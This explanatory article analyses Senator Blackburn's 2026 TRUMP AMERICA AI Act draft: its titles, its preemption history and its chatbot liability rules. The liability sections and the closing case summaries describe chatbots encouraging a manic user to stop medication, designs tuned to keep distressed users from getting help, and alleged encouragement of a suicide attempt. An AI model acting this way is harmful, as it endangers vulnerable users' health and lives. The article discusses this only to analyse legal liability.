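# Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act: the discussion draft of March 2026

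## What the draft is and what it contains

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States law on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Marsha Blackburn released the text on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its own recommendations to Congress. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had helped defeat a ban on state AI laws in 2025. The text is 291 pages long and has 17 main parts, called titles. It covers subjects including chatbots, children's apps, copyright, electricity bills and the testing of powerful AI models. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed so far.

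Section 1 of the bill text from Blackburn's office gives the Act's full title as "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos ...". The capital letters before "Act" spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. Blackburn's office uses the short name in its publicity, but the bill text does not include it.

Blackburn released a discussion draft, which is bill text that a legislator circulates for comment before formally introducing it. The first page follows the template of an ordinary Senate bill, which can mislead readers. It leaves the bill number blank after the "S." and says that Mrs. Blackburn introduced the bill and that it went to a committee, whose name is also blank. Neither step had happened, and on 26 March Latham & Watkins still described the bill as not yet introduced. A discussion draft has no legal force. According to the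 law firm Alston & Bird, the usual next steps are to collect reactions from federal agencies and affected companies and to look for other senators willing to sponsor the bill. The bill would get a number and a committee only after that, and it would still need to pass both chambers and then either be signed by the president or survive a veto through an override.

Blackburn presented the draft as "one federal rulebook" that would write into statute President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. In the press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office grouped most of the contents under "4 Cs", the groups that the law is meant to protect:

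- **Children:** Titles I, III, IV, V and VII
- **Creators:** Titles XII to XV
- **Conservatives:** Titles VIII and XVI
- **Communities:** Titles II, VI and XI

Titles IX and X, on research and standards, are under a separate innovation heading. The headings don't fully describe what the titles cover. Title III would repeal the main liability shield for websites and Title VII would let people sue AI developers, and both would apply to adults as much as to children. The "Communities" heading includes testing advanced AI for loss of human control.

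### The 17 titles

The table gives each title's main effect and the earlier bill whose name it carries, if any. It follows the bill text, which is sometimes narrower than the official summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Blackburn's office (March 2026). For example, the summary describes Title I as a duty on "AI developers", but the text covers only chatbot developers.

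| Title | What it would do | Earlier bill named in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Require chatbot developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to users | None |
| II | Make public companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs and hiring every quarter | None |
| III | Repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post | Sunset Section 230 Act |
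| IV | Set safety duties for platforms that people under 17 use, and let all users switch off ranking based on their personal data | Kids Online Safety Act |
| V | Require age checks for chatbots and bar people under 18 from AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or emotional support | GUARD Act |
| VI | Make developers of the most computing-intensive AI systems take part in federal testing before deployment | None |
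| VII | Let injured people and governments sue AI developers, and sometimes the businesses that use their systems | AI LEAD Act |
| VIII | Require yearly outside audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias | None |
| IX | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body for voluntary AI testing, a basis in statute, and fund prize competitions | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act |
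| X | Set up a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers | None |
| XI | Press data center operators to pay for the power supply they need | None |
| XII | Give people a right over digital replicas, realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or appearance | NO FAKES Act |
| XIII | Let copyright owners subpoena records of the works used to train an AI model | TRAIN Act |
| XIV | Promote labels showing where digital content came from, and bar commercial AI training on labeled works without consent | COPIED Act |
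| XV | Declare that unlicensed AI training is not fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying | None |
| XVI | Limit federal agencies to buying language models built on "unbiased" principles | None |
| XVII | Preserve generally applicable law, keep the rest of the Act alive if a court strikes down a part, and set the starting date | None |

Eight titles carry the name of another bill. Seven give it in the heading or opening section, while Title XIV gives only the long form, "Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act", which abbreviates to COPIED. Blackburn's office confirms that two of the eight, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, are bipartisan bills she had introduced before. A shared name is good evidence that a title derives from the earlier bill, but not that the wording is identical. Titles without another bill's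 name may also have earlier sources. Title XVI, according to her office, codifies a Trump order against "woke AI" in government, and Latham & Watkins trace Title XI to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment by large AI companies that households will not pay for their data centers' electricity.

The draft is inconsistent in places. A definition in Title IV relies on an amendment attributed to section 431(a), but section 431 only defines terms for a different subtitle. Another clause of Title IV says its rules don't change the meaning of Section 230, although Title III would repeal Section 230 altogether. Title I governs chatbot developers, yet its clause on state lawsuits authorizes action against a "covered platform", a term that neither Title I nor the general definitions explain. The drafters probably pasted in older text and missed some cross-references. Comments on the draft can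 catch such errors, but until someone fixes them, the reach of a few provisions is uncertain.

### Legal terms used throughout

**Preemption** means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules on a subject, to an extent that depends largely on the wording it chooses. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules. Title IV is a floor because it would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and it expressly allows states to protect minors more. For example, it would require platforms to turn on parental controls by default for children they know to be under 13, and a state could extend that requirement to everyone under 18. A federal *ceiling* also forbids stricter state rules. Title XII comes closest to a ceiling. It would displace many state claims over digital replicas in creative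 works, but with large exceptions, including claims under existing state law.

A **savings clause** lists the laws that an Act leaves in force. Title V has one for any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the title does. Title XVII has a much broader one for any "generally applicable law". The term roughly means law that does not single out AI, but its exact scope is disputed, and whether many state AI laws stay in force could depend on it.

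**FTC enforcement** means action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Under Titles I, IV, VIII and XIV, a violation counts as breaking an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This matters because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek civil penalties from one that knowingly breaks such a rule.

In **suits by state attorneys general**, a state's chief legal officer goes to court on behalf of its residents. Title I is typical. The state may seek compensation for residents or a court order to stop the conduct. It must normally send the FTC a copy of its complaint before filing, and the FTC may then join the case and move it to federal court. If the FTC has already sued over a violation, no state may separately sue the same defendant over that violation until the FTC's case ends. Remedies vary by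 title. Under Title V, for example, a state could obtain only a court order to stop the conduct, not compensation.

**A private right of action** lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government to act. Titles VII, XII and XIV include one, and Title VII allows both individual and group suits. Title I does not, so someone harmed by a chatbot would have to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to take the case, or sue under Title VII or ordinary state law. Title II has an unusual version that would let any person sue a company that failed to file its jobs report, but the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, would go to the Treasury rather than to the person who sued.

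### General definitions and starting dates

Section 2 of the draft defines a few terms for the whole Act. It uses a 2020 statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans, and so includes far more than chatbots.

The draft defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as software that produces new content or responses that its developer or operator has not fully fixed in advance, and that takes open-ended input, in ordinary language or in several media, and adapts its output to it. This clearly covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but not a phone menu with recorded answers. The definition exempts software that gives only "contextualized replies" and is also unable to respond on a range of topics outside a narrow purpose. This exemption is hard to apply to a narrow product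 built on a general language model, such as an airline's booking assistant that has been instructed to discuss only flights. If customers can coax the assistant into talking about their health or their marriage, it is able to leave its purpose and may legally be a chatbot. The draft also doesn't define "contextualized replies", which makes the exemption even harder to apply.

A "covered entity" is any person or organization, federal agencies included, that develops, deploys or operates AI and meets at least one size threshold set by the FTC. The draft gives two examples, annual revenue above $500 million and handling the data of more than 1 million people a year, but the FTC could choose other numbers. This general definition, at the front of the bill, applies to only one duty, the yearly ethics training for staff in Title VIII, because Titles II, V and XI each define the term separately.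 The definition of "minor" also varies. It means someone under 17 in the platform rules of Title IV and someone under 18 in the chatbot rules of Title V.

Unless a provision sets another date, the Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. The main exceptions are these:

- **At once:** the copyright subpoenas of Title XIII
- **After one year:** the right to switch off personalized ranking in Title IV
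- **After 18 months:** most of the other platform rules in Title IV
- **After two years:** the repeal of Section 230, and the duty on makers of content-creation tools to offer origin labels under Title XIV

Some deadlines fall before the default starting date. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up its testing program under Title VI, three months before that date. It is unclear whether such a deadline counts as an exception.

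### What disappeared after December

Before the March draft, Blackburn's office published an outline without bill text on 19 December 2025. The outline and the March summary are both called *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, so they are easy to confuse. The December one has 26 numbered sections, and the March one is organized by the bill's titles.

The March draft replaces the partial reform of Section 230 proposed in December with full repeal, and the proposed Federal AI Safety Institute with CAISI. It drops seven other December ideas without replacing them.

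| Dropped from the December outline | Nearest thing in the March draft |
|---|---|
| Duties on large developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, with preemption of state laws on the same subject (section 4) | The testing program in Title VI, which the outline already listed separately |
| Annual progress reports from companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (section 14) | Title VI would have the Energy Department assess the prospect of "superintelligence", but without annual company reports |
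| Use of federal land and cleaned-up toxic waste sites for housing, data centers or power plants (section 15) | None |
| A housing fund for veterans and middle-class workers (section 16) | None |
| Limited protection from antitrust law for copyright owners who license works to AI companies as a group (section 21) | None |
| First call for American businesses on advanced AI chips before export to China and other countries of concern (section 22) | A task for CAISI in Title IX, to examine weak points in the hardware supply chain |
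| Competition and data rules for platforms whose US users equal at least 34% of the population (section 23) | None |

The first row matters most to the claim that the draft would create a single rulebook. In December, Blackburn's office proposed overriding state laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable models and replacing them with federal duties. The March text contains neither the override nor those duties.

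The March draft keeps only part of three more proposals from the outline. The outline would have let individuals sue companies that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without explicit consent; the draft keeps protections for copyright owners but drops the right to sue over personal data. The outline would also have made AI companies publish records of the data they used, with monthly updates for models that continuously draw on new content. Title XIII instead lets each copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena, limited to that owner's own works. Title I keeps the duty of care but drops the requirement that AI platforms regularly assess how their algorithms, engagement features and data practices contribute to harm.

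## How Blackburn went from defeating a ban on state AI laws to drafting national rules

Less than nine months before she released the March draft, Blackburn led the Republicans who fought to keep state AI laws in force. House Republicans had written a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Supporters said companies could not cope with different rules in every state. PBS quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with 50 sets of rules. The moratorium would have suspended the state rules without creating federal ones.

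### The moratorium and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The House text stopped states from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It exempted generally applicable laws, laws that make AI easier to adopt and provisions with criminal penalties. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, kept most of this but removed the exemption for criminal penalties. It also replaced the outright ban with a loss of federal broadband subsidies for states that regulated AI.

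Blackburn worried most about the ban's effect on Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024. The law makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission, which matters a great deal to Nashville's musicians. TIME (2025) described the city's music industry and children's online safety as two of her core issues.

It was unclear whether the moratorium would have applied to the ELVIS Act. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), Iskandar Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reviewed a sample of state laws and rated this one "possibly" void. The 2024 law deals specifically with AI, but the older Tennessee statute it amended, on the commercial use of a person's identity, does not. A court would probably see an AI regulation if it looked only at the amendment, but might see a generally applicable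 law if it looked at the whole statute. Haykel gave the same rating to several child safety laws, including New York's limits on addictive feeds, because "automated decision systems" could include the software that ranks posts. Cruz rejected the concern about Tennessee's law, telling Privacy Daily (2025) that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act."

Blackburn's opposition to the moratorium was conditional from early on. On 21 May 2025 she chaired a hearing on the NO FAKES Act, her bill on digital replicas. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), she said Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". On 18 June, beside Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, she said again that the country needed "a national standard" and that the states were filling the gap until it had one. Tennessee's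 attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said at the same event that even ordinary consumer law might be at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025) records that he expected technology companies to claim protection for any product with an AI component.

Blackburn had reason to doubt that a national standard would come soon. Her Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate in July 2024 with 91 votes, but the House never voted on it, her office notes.

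### The five-year compromise

Blackburn was more flexible in private. In late June, Axios (2025) obtained a proposal she had sent to Cruz for a two-year pause. It would have exempted all existing state AI laws, along with rules on children's online safety and civil wrongs, so it would mainly have held back new legislation. Her spokesperson said she still opposed Cruz's provision and was willing to work with him so that Congress did not block states "without a national standard in place to regulate AI."

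On 29 June the two senators agreed on a different text that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed the kinds of state law it was meant to exempt, including laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the exemptions and, as Axios (2025) reported, dropped her plan to propose removing the moratorium from the bill.

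Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, published an analysis the same evening, *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They concluded that the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, because the list ended by requiring exempt laws to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. They thought this requirement more likely applied to every item on the list than to only the last one, judge-made common law, partly because of a comma and partly because common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI in particular. The ELVIS Act could easily fail such a test, since it is aimed almost entirely at AI and its costs fall on AI companies.

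If Tennessee had sued the maker of a voice-cloning app under the act, the company could have argued that the act burdened AI disproportionately and that the moratorium therefore blocked the case. Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could also sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. On this point the compromise may have been worse for the states than the text it replaced, which had exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how much they burdened AI.

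Cantwell made a similar argument in more political terms, calling the deal "Section 230 on steroids". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, her staff warned that social media companies would use the burden test against pending lawsuits over harm to children. The Consumer Federation of America, in a statement reprinted in the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, complained that the new wording was worse for the public and better for AI companies than the old wording. But the free-market R Street Institute, in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, welcomed the deal as a major compromise that shortened the pause and made the exemptions clearer. It is hard to see how the exemptions were clearer when a court would have had to settle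 what the burden test meant.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn joined Cantwell, on 30 June, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) prints her full statement, in which she thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She also said Congress could not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework".

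Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. Outside Congress, opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Still, the margin exaggerates how many senators objected to preemption. Cruz himself urged the chamber to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed, so senators could vote for the amendment without supporting state regulation.

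### From "AI amnesty" to a draft law

Blackburn explained the result in an op-ed on 7 July, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025). She wrote that states had "every right" to protect their residents until Congress acted, and she added the NO FAKES Act to her list of federal laws that should come first. She also praised the process by which states can respond quickly to a new problem and Congress can later, "if necessary", choose the best of their approaches as national standards.

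By October she sounded more eager for a national standard. At a CNBC event in Nashville, she called a federal preemption standard "imperative", according to the article her office reposted as *Blackburn to CNBC* (2025). She said states had stepped in because Washington had failed to.

The next attempt at a moratorium came within weeks. In November, Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* reported that the White House wanted one in the annual defense bill, or else an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws. House Republicans backed away from the defense bill plan. Fox News grouped Blackburn with the Republican senators who had blocked the summer moratorium, and her spokesperson said she would keep working to pass federal standards that would "rein in Big Tech companies".

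President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December, and Blackburn published her outline eight days later. She said in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "instead of pushing AI amnesty", the president had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards and protections". Opponents use "AI amnesty" to mean suspending state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. In the same release, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser, credited Blackburn with defeating "the AI amnesty push" over the summer.

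Blackburn praised Trump generously, although his administration had backed the summer moratorium and pressed for another in November. The December order called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws, but it also called for a proposed national standard that Congress could enact, and Blackburn took up that part.

On 18 March 2026, the day she released the bill text, Blackburn told a Commerce Committee hearing that "the president asked me to take a shot at drafting this" and described the result as "just a guideline" for where to start. A White House spokesperson did not directly address her proposal when Roll Call asked about it for *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, so her statement is the only direct evidence of the request. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* gives her account some support, citing an unnamed source who said she had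 been working on the draft with the White House. The same source said her office had shown Cruz a copy before the release. By then Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee.

### Did she reverse herself?

Blackburn changed how she talked about state AI laws. In July 2025 she said they were filling a gap that Congress had left, and she described the freedom to pass them as part of an "essential process". In December she said that a "patchwork of state laws" had "hindered AI innovation", as supporters of the ban had argued all along. She now wanted "one federal rulebook", and she named it after President Trump, whose administration had supported the ban she defeated.

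Her campaign might help explain such a change, since a Republican running statewide has good reason to stay close to Trump. But the campaign also gave her reason to defend Tennessee's laws and musicians. Roll Call and Axios both mentioned that she was running, but neither linked it to a change in her views on preemption.

The argument that she reversed her position also assumes that she once opposed preemption as such, but her own statements suggest she did not. On the other reading, she objected only to displacing state laws before federal protections existed. She said so in May 2025, before the Senate had published its version of the moratorium, and again in June, July and October. At the May hearing she was promoting the NO FAKES Act, which would itself have set a national rule. YouTube's head of music policy, Suzana Carlos, told her there that the bill would remove the need for "a patchwork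 of inconsistent legal frameworks". Some of the moratorium's critics evidently did not see the March draft as a betrayal. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had published Haykel's warning, among the draft's supporters.

This second reading also depends on the draft providing the protections she had demanded, and it provides only some of them. Titles IV and XII carry over the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. The "online privacy framework" that she named on 1 July and again on 7 July is missing. Title IV has some rules on personal data, mostly for minors, but none of the 17 titles is a general consumer privacy law, and the draft omits the December outline's right to sue over personal data.

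Neither account fits the negotiations of June 2025 well. Blackburn offered Cruz a two-year pause and accepted a five-year one, which a senator who opposed preemption on principle would not have done. Nor would a senator who insisted on federal protections first, because neither text contained any. Both times Blackburn tried to save particular laws, above all those on children and on voice and likeness, but when she accepted the five-year pause she was ready to let it apply to others. Colorado's law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, for example, was not on the list of exemptions that she accepted on 29 June.

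A constant condition therefore fits Blackburn's record better than a reversal does, but the condition was narrower than she usually made it sound. She wanted protections for children and performers to be secure, under either state or federal law, before Congress suspended other state AI laws. Her opinion of those other laws did change, since she praised state experiments in July but complained about a patchwork in December.

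## When AI developers and deployers would be liable for harm

Blackburn had argued that Congress should pass its own protections for people before displacing state AI laws. The broadest protections in the March draft are the liability rules in Titles I and VII. Title I would impose a duty of care on companies that build chatbots, and only governments could enforce it. Title VII would treat every AI system as a product and let people sue for compensation when a defective one harms them.

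### The duty of care for chatbot developers

Section 101, the only section in Title I, requires every developer of an AI chatbot to "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of the chatbot to prevent and mitigate harms to users. The duty covers a harm only if a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the developer could reasonably have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development and operation were "contributing factors" to it.

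The first part excludes harm that a developer could hardly foresee, such as harm that follows when a user finds a secret threat in a soup recipe. A developer can foresee that some users will talk to a general assistant about suicide, because users already do. The second part is fairly easy to satisfy. A contributing factor need not be the main cause, so a developer could not end the case just by showing that the user was already ill. The developer might argue that design, development and operation must all have contributed, because the draft joins them with "and". The duty would then not cover a safety filter that failed because of an operating error. A court would probably reject that reading, but replacing "and" with "or" would remove the doubt.

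Title I doesn't define "harms" or "developer", so it is unclear, for example, whether the duty covers financial loss. It protects only users. If a user attacked a relative after months of delusional conversations with a chatbot, Title I would not cover the relative's injuries.

The FTC would have to write rules setting "minimum reasonable safeguards". These might require a chatbot to recognize signs of a crisis, or its developer to test it with vulnerable users in mind. The draft sets no deadline for the rules, and the duty would take effect even if they weren't ready. The law firm Fox Rothschild called the duty "vague" but thought the rules would mitigate the problem. They would do so only partly, because nothing in section 101 guarantees that a developer who meets the minimum counts as having taken reasonable care.

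A chatbot company could ask a court to dismiss a state's lawsuit to enforce the duty, because the clause on state lawsuits refers to a "covered platform" instead of a developer. The state would answer that only developers can violate Title I, so the clause makes no sense unless it includes them. The FTC would not have this problem, because it could act against "any person that violates this title".

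### Four grounds for suing a developer

Title VII comes almost word for word from the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Its main provision declares AI systems to be products. Without such a rule, courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of expression. As George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains, calling it a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive". Title VII would also apply to other AI systems, such as a car's driving software or a hospital's diagnostic system.

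Section 711 gives claimants four grounds for liability. For each, they must show that their account is more likely true than not, and that the developer's failure or the product's defect was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning one connected closely enough to it for the law to assign responsibility.

The first ground is that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system. "Design" includes choosing the training data, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the finished system, so a developer could not defend itself just by saying that nobody programmed the harmful behavior. But the claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops a role-play once the user describes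 a suicide plan.

The claimant can skip that proof if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the draft doesn't define. It might fit a companion chatbot whose maker deliberately tuned it to keep distressed users from logging off to get help. It would be hard to apply to a general assistant that usually handles conversations with distressed users well but sometimes fails.

Two other rules would help claimants in design cases. First, a court could infer a defect from the incident itself if product defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind. This would be more useful after a self-driving car hits a wall than after a suicide, which has many possible causes. Second, a system that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that the law addresses. If courts accept the FTC's chatbot safeguards as such a regulation,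 users suing under Title VII could rely on a breach of Title I's rules. If a system complies, a court could take that into account but still find a defect.

The second ground is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. The claimant must prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. The moment a product leaves the developer's control is hard to identify for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers and changes every few weeks. The developer need not warn about dangers that are open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the draft presumes that no danger is obvious to someone under 18.

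The third is breach of an express warranty, which is a specific promise or factual statement about the product. If a company advertised that its chatbot always referred suicidal users to a crisis line, and the chatbot didn't, an injured user would not have to prove that the company was careless.

The fourth is strict liability, which applies to a product that was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it, even if people later misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care" and had never dealt with the claimant.

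It is unclear how strict this last ground is, because a cross-reference in the draft attaches the requirement of an alternative design to the first ground, negligent design, but not to strict liability. A claimant could therefore argue that the fourth ground requires proof of neither carelessness nor a better design, which would make the first ground almost pointless. Developers would reply that a design can't be "defective" unless a safer one was available. The confusion arises because Title VII combines rules from two summaries of tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its strict liability rule comes from the 1965 summary, and its alternative-design test comes from the 1998 summary, which largely abandoned the older approach for design cases. The draft doesn't explain how the two fit together.

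### Harms, claimants and contracts

Title VII covers physical injury, illness, death and damage to property other than the AI system itself. It also covers financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Relatives could claim for losses that follow from any of these harms. Ordinary product liability law covers fewer kinds of harm and usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

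Covering reputational injury would extend a law about defective products to defamation. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to end Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI. Under Title VII, a plaintiff like Starbuck might call the false statement a product defect and claim strict liability. That claim would probably fail on constitutional grounds. The Supreme Court requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and a statute can't remove that requirement by calling the claim product liability.

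Under section 731, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue in federal court. The section does not mention businesses, although the headings of sections 711 and 712 refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and the draft's definition of a claimant includes companies. A retailer that lost money through a faulty AI pricing tool might therefore have no claim of its own under Title VII. Successful plaintiffs could obtain compensation, legal fees and court orders to stop the conduct. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the draft does not set their amount.

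Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The period would not run while a claimant was under 18, or while mental illness or intellectual disability left them unable to make decisions about their legal rights. These rules could matter to people who say a chatbot drove them into psychosis, since they may take months or years to see the connection.

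The AI LEAD Act would also have applied to harms that occurred before its enactment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raised due process and fairness concerns. Blackburn's draft omits that provision. Courts generally presume that a new liability does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so Title VII would probably not help people who were injured before it took effect.

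Section 721 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that Title VII covers. This would apply both to developers' contracts with deployers and to the terms and conditions that users accept. A clause sending every dispute to private arbitration would probably be void, because it keeps the user out of court. A ban on group lawsuits would probably be void too. A cap on damages would be void only if a court found it unreasonable.

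Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making an AI system available there. Sections 741 to 743 would require them to register the agent with the US attorney general, who would publish a list of agents and could ask a court to stop violations. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless praises this requirement. It notes that serving papers on a Chinese company through the Hague Convention, the usual international route, is especially slow. An agent would make a foreign company easier to sue, but would not ensure that the company had assets in the United States to pay a judgment.

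### When a business that uses AI counts as its developer

A "deployer" under Title VII is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. The term covers a bank with a customer service bot and, read literally, a person using a chatbot at home. Section 712 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system or causes harm by intentionally misusing it.

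A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. Changes that only reduce risk don't count, and neither does using the system as the developer intended. If the developer has not specified an intended use, courts would infer it from how and to whom the developer distributed the system. A hospital that reprogrammed a scheduling assistant to recommend drug doses, for example, would have substantially modified it.

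If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, section 732 lets the claimant hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that has neither modified nor misused the system.

When both the developer and the deployer are at fault, the draft makes them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This combines two incompatible rules. Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant, whereas liability for a portion limits each to its own share. If the developer caused 90% of the harm and had no money, the deployer would owe the whole sum under the first rule but only a tenth under the second.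 Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes the rule simply as joint and several liability.

### A counseling chatbot under both titles

Suppose a startup licenses a general language model from a large AI company. The startup fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on a smaller set of counseling conversations and sells it to adults as a counseling chatbot. During a manic episode, a man with bipolar disorder tells the chatbot that he wants to stop his medication. The chatbot encourages him, and weeks later he attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries.

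The startup would have a weak argument that Title I's exemption for narrow-purpose software covers its product, since people in counseling talk about work, money, family and much else. The startup is clearly a developer because it designed and operates the chatbot. The AI company built only the underlying model, so it is less clear whether it is also a developer of "such chatbot."

The harm was foreseeable, since people with serious mental illness are an obvious part of the market for counseling. The man's illness would not defeat the case if the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the harm. The main dispute would be over whether the startup took reasonable care, for example by testing the chatbot on conversations about medication and giving it a way to bring in a human counselor. If the FTC or a state won, the startup could face penalties or have to compensate the state's residents. The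 man could not start the case himself.

He could sue under Title VII. To prove negligent design, he might point to a version of the chatbot that refused to endorse stopping medication and referred the user to a doctor. If the original model did this before fine-tuning, that would be strong evidence against the startup. He might also argue that the startup failed to warn users with bipolar disorder, or that it broke an advertised promise that the service was as safe as a licensed therapist. His injuries, medical bills and distress are covered harms. The startup would point to his illness and other events in his life to dispute proximate cause. Title VII has no rule on whether a claimant's own conduct reduces the damages, so the court would have to supply one.

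How the two companies share responsibility would depend largely on their license.

| Terms of the license | The startup | The AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Allows counseling products | Has made no substantial modification, because the AI company authorized the change | Could be liable on any ground the man proves |
| Doesn't mention counseling | Liable as a developer if the AI company could not reasonably have anticipated the change | Exposed if it sold the model for general use and could expect such products |
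| Forbids counseling products | Probably liable as a developer, for substantial modification and perhaps intentional misuse | Avoids strict liability only if the modification alone caused the harm; the man could still allege negligence |

In the first case, the startup might still be liable. Title VII defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and it expressly includes fine-tuning in design. A startup that fine-tuned a model could therefore be a developer from the start, even if its changes weren't substantial modifications. That reading would make much of section 712 unnecessary, and the draft doesn't resolve the conflict.

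The startup's terms of service could not force the man into arbitration. If the AI company were foreign and beyond the court's reach, the startup could be liable for the AI company's faults as well as its own.

### What chatbot lawsuits had established by late 2026

Claims much like the example were already in court under state law. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). Pennsylvania accused Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, of offering chatbots that practiced medicine without a license (Law360, *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

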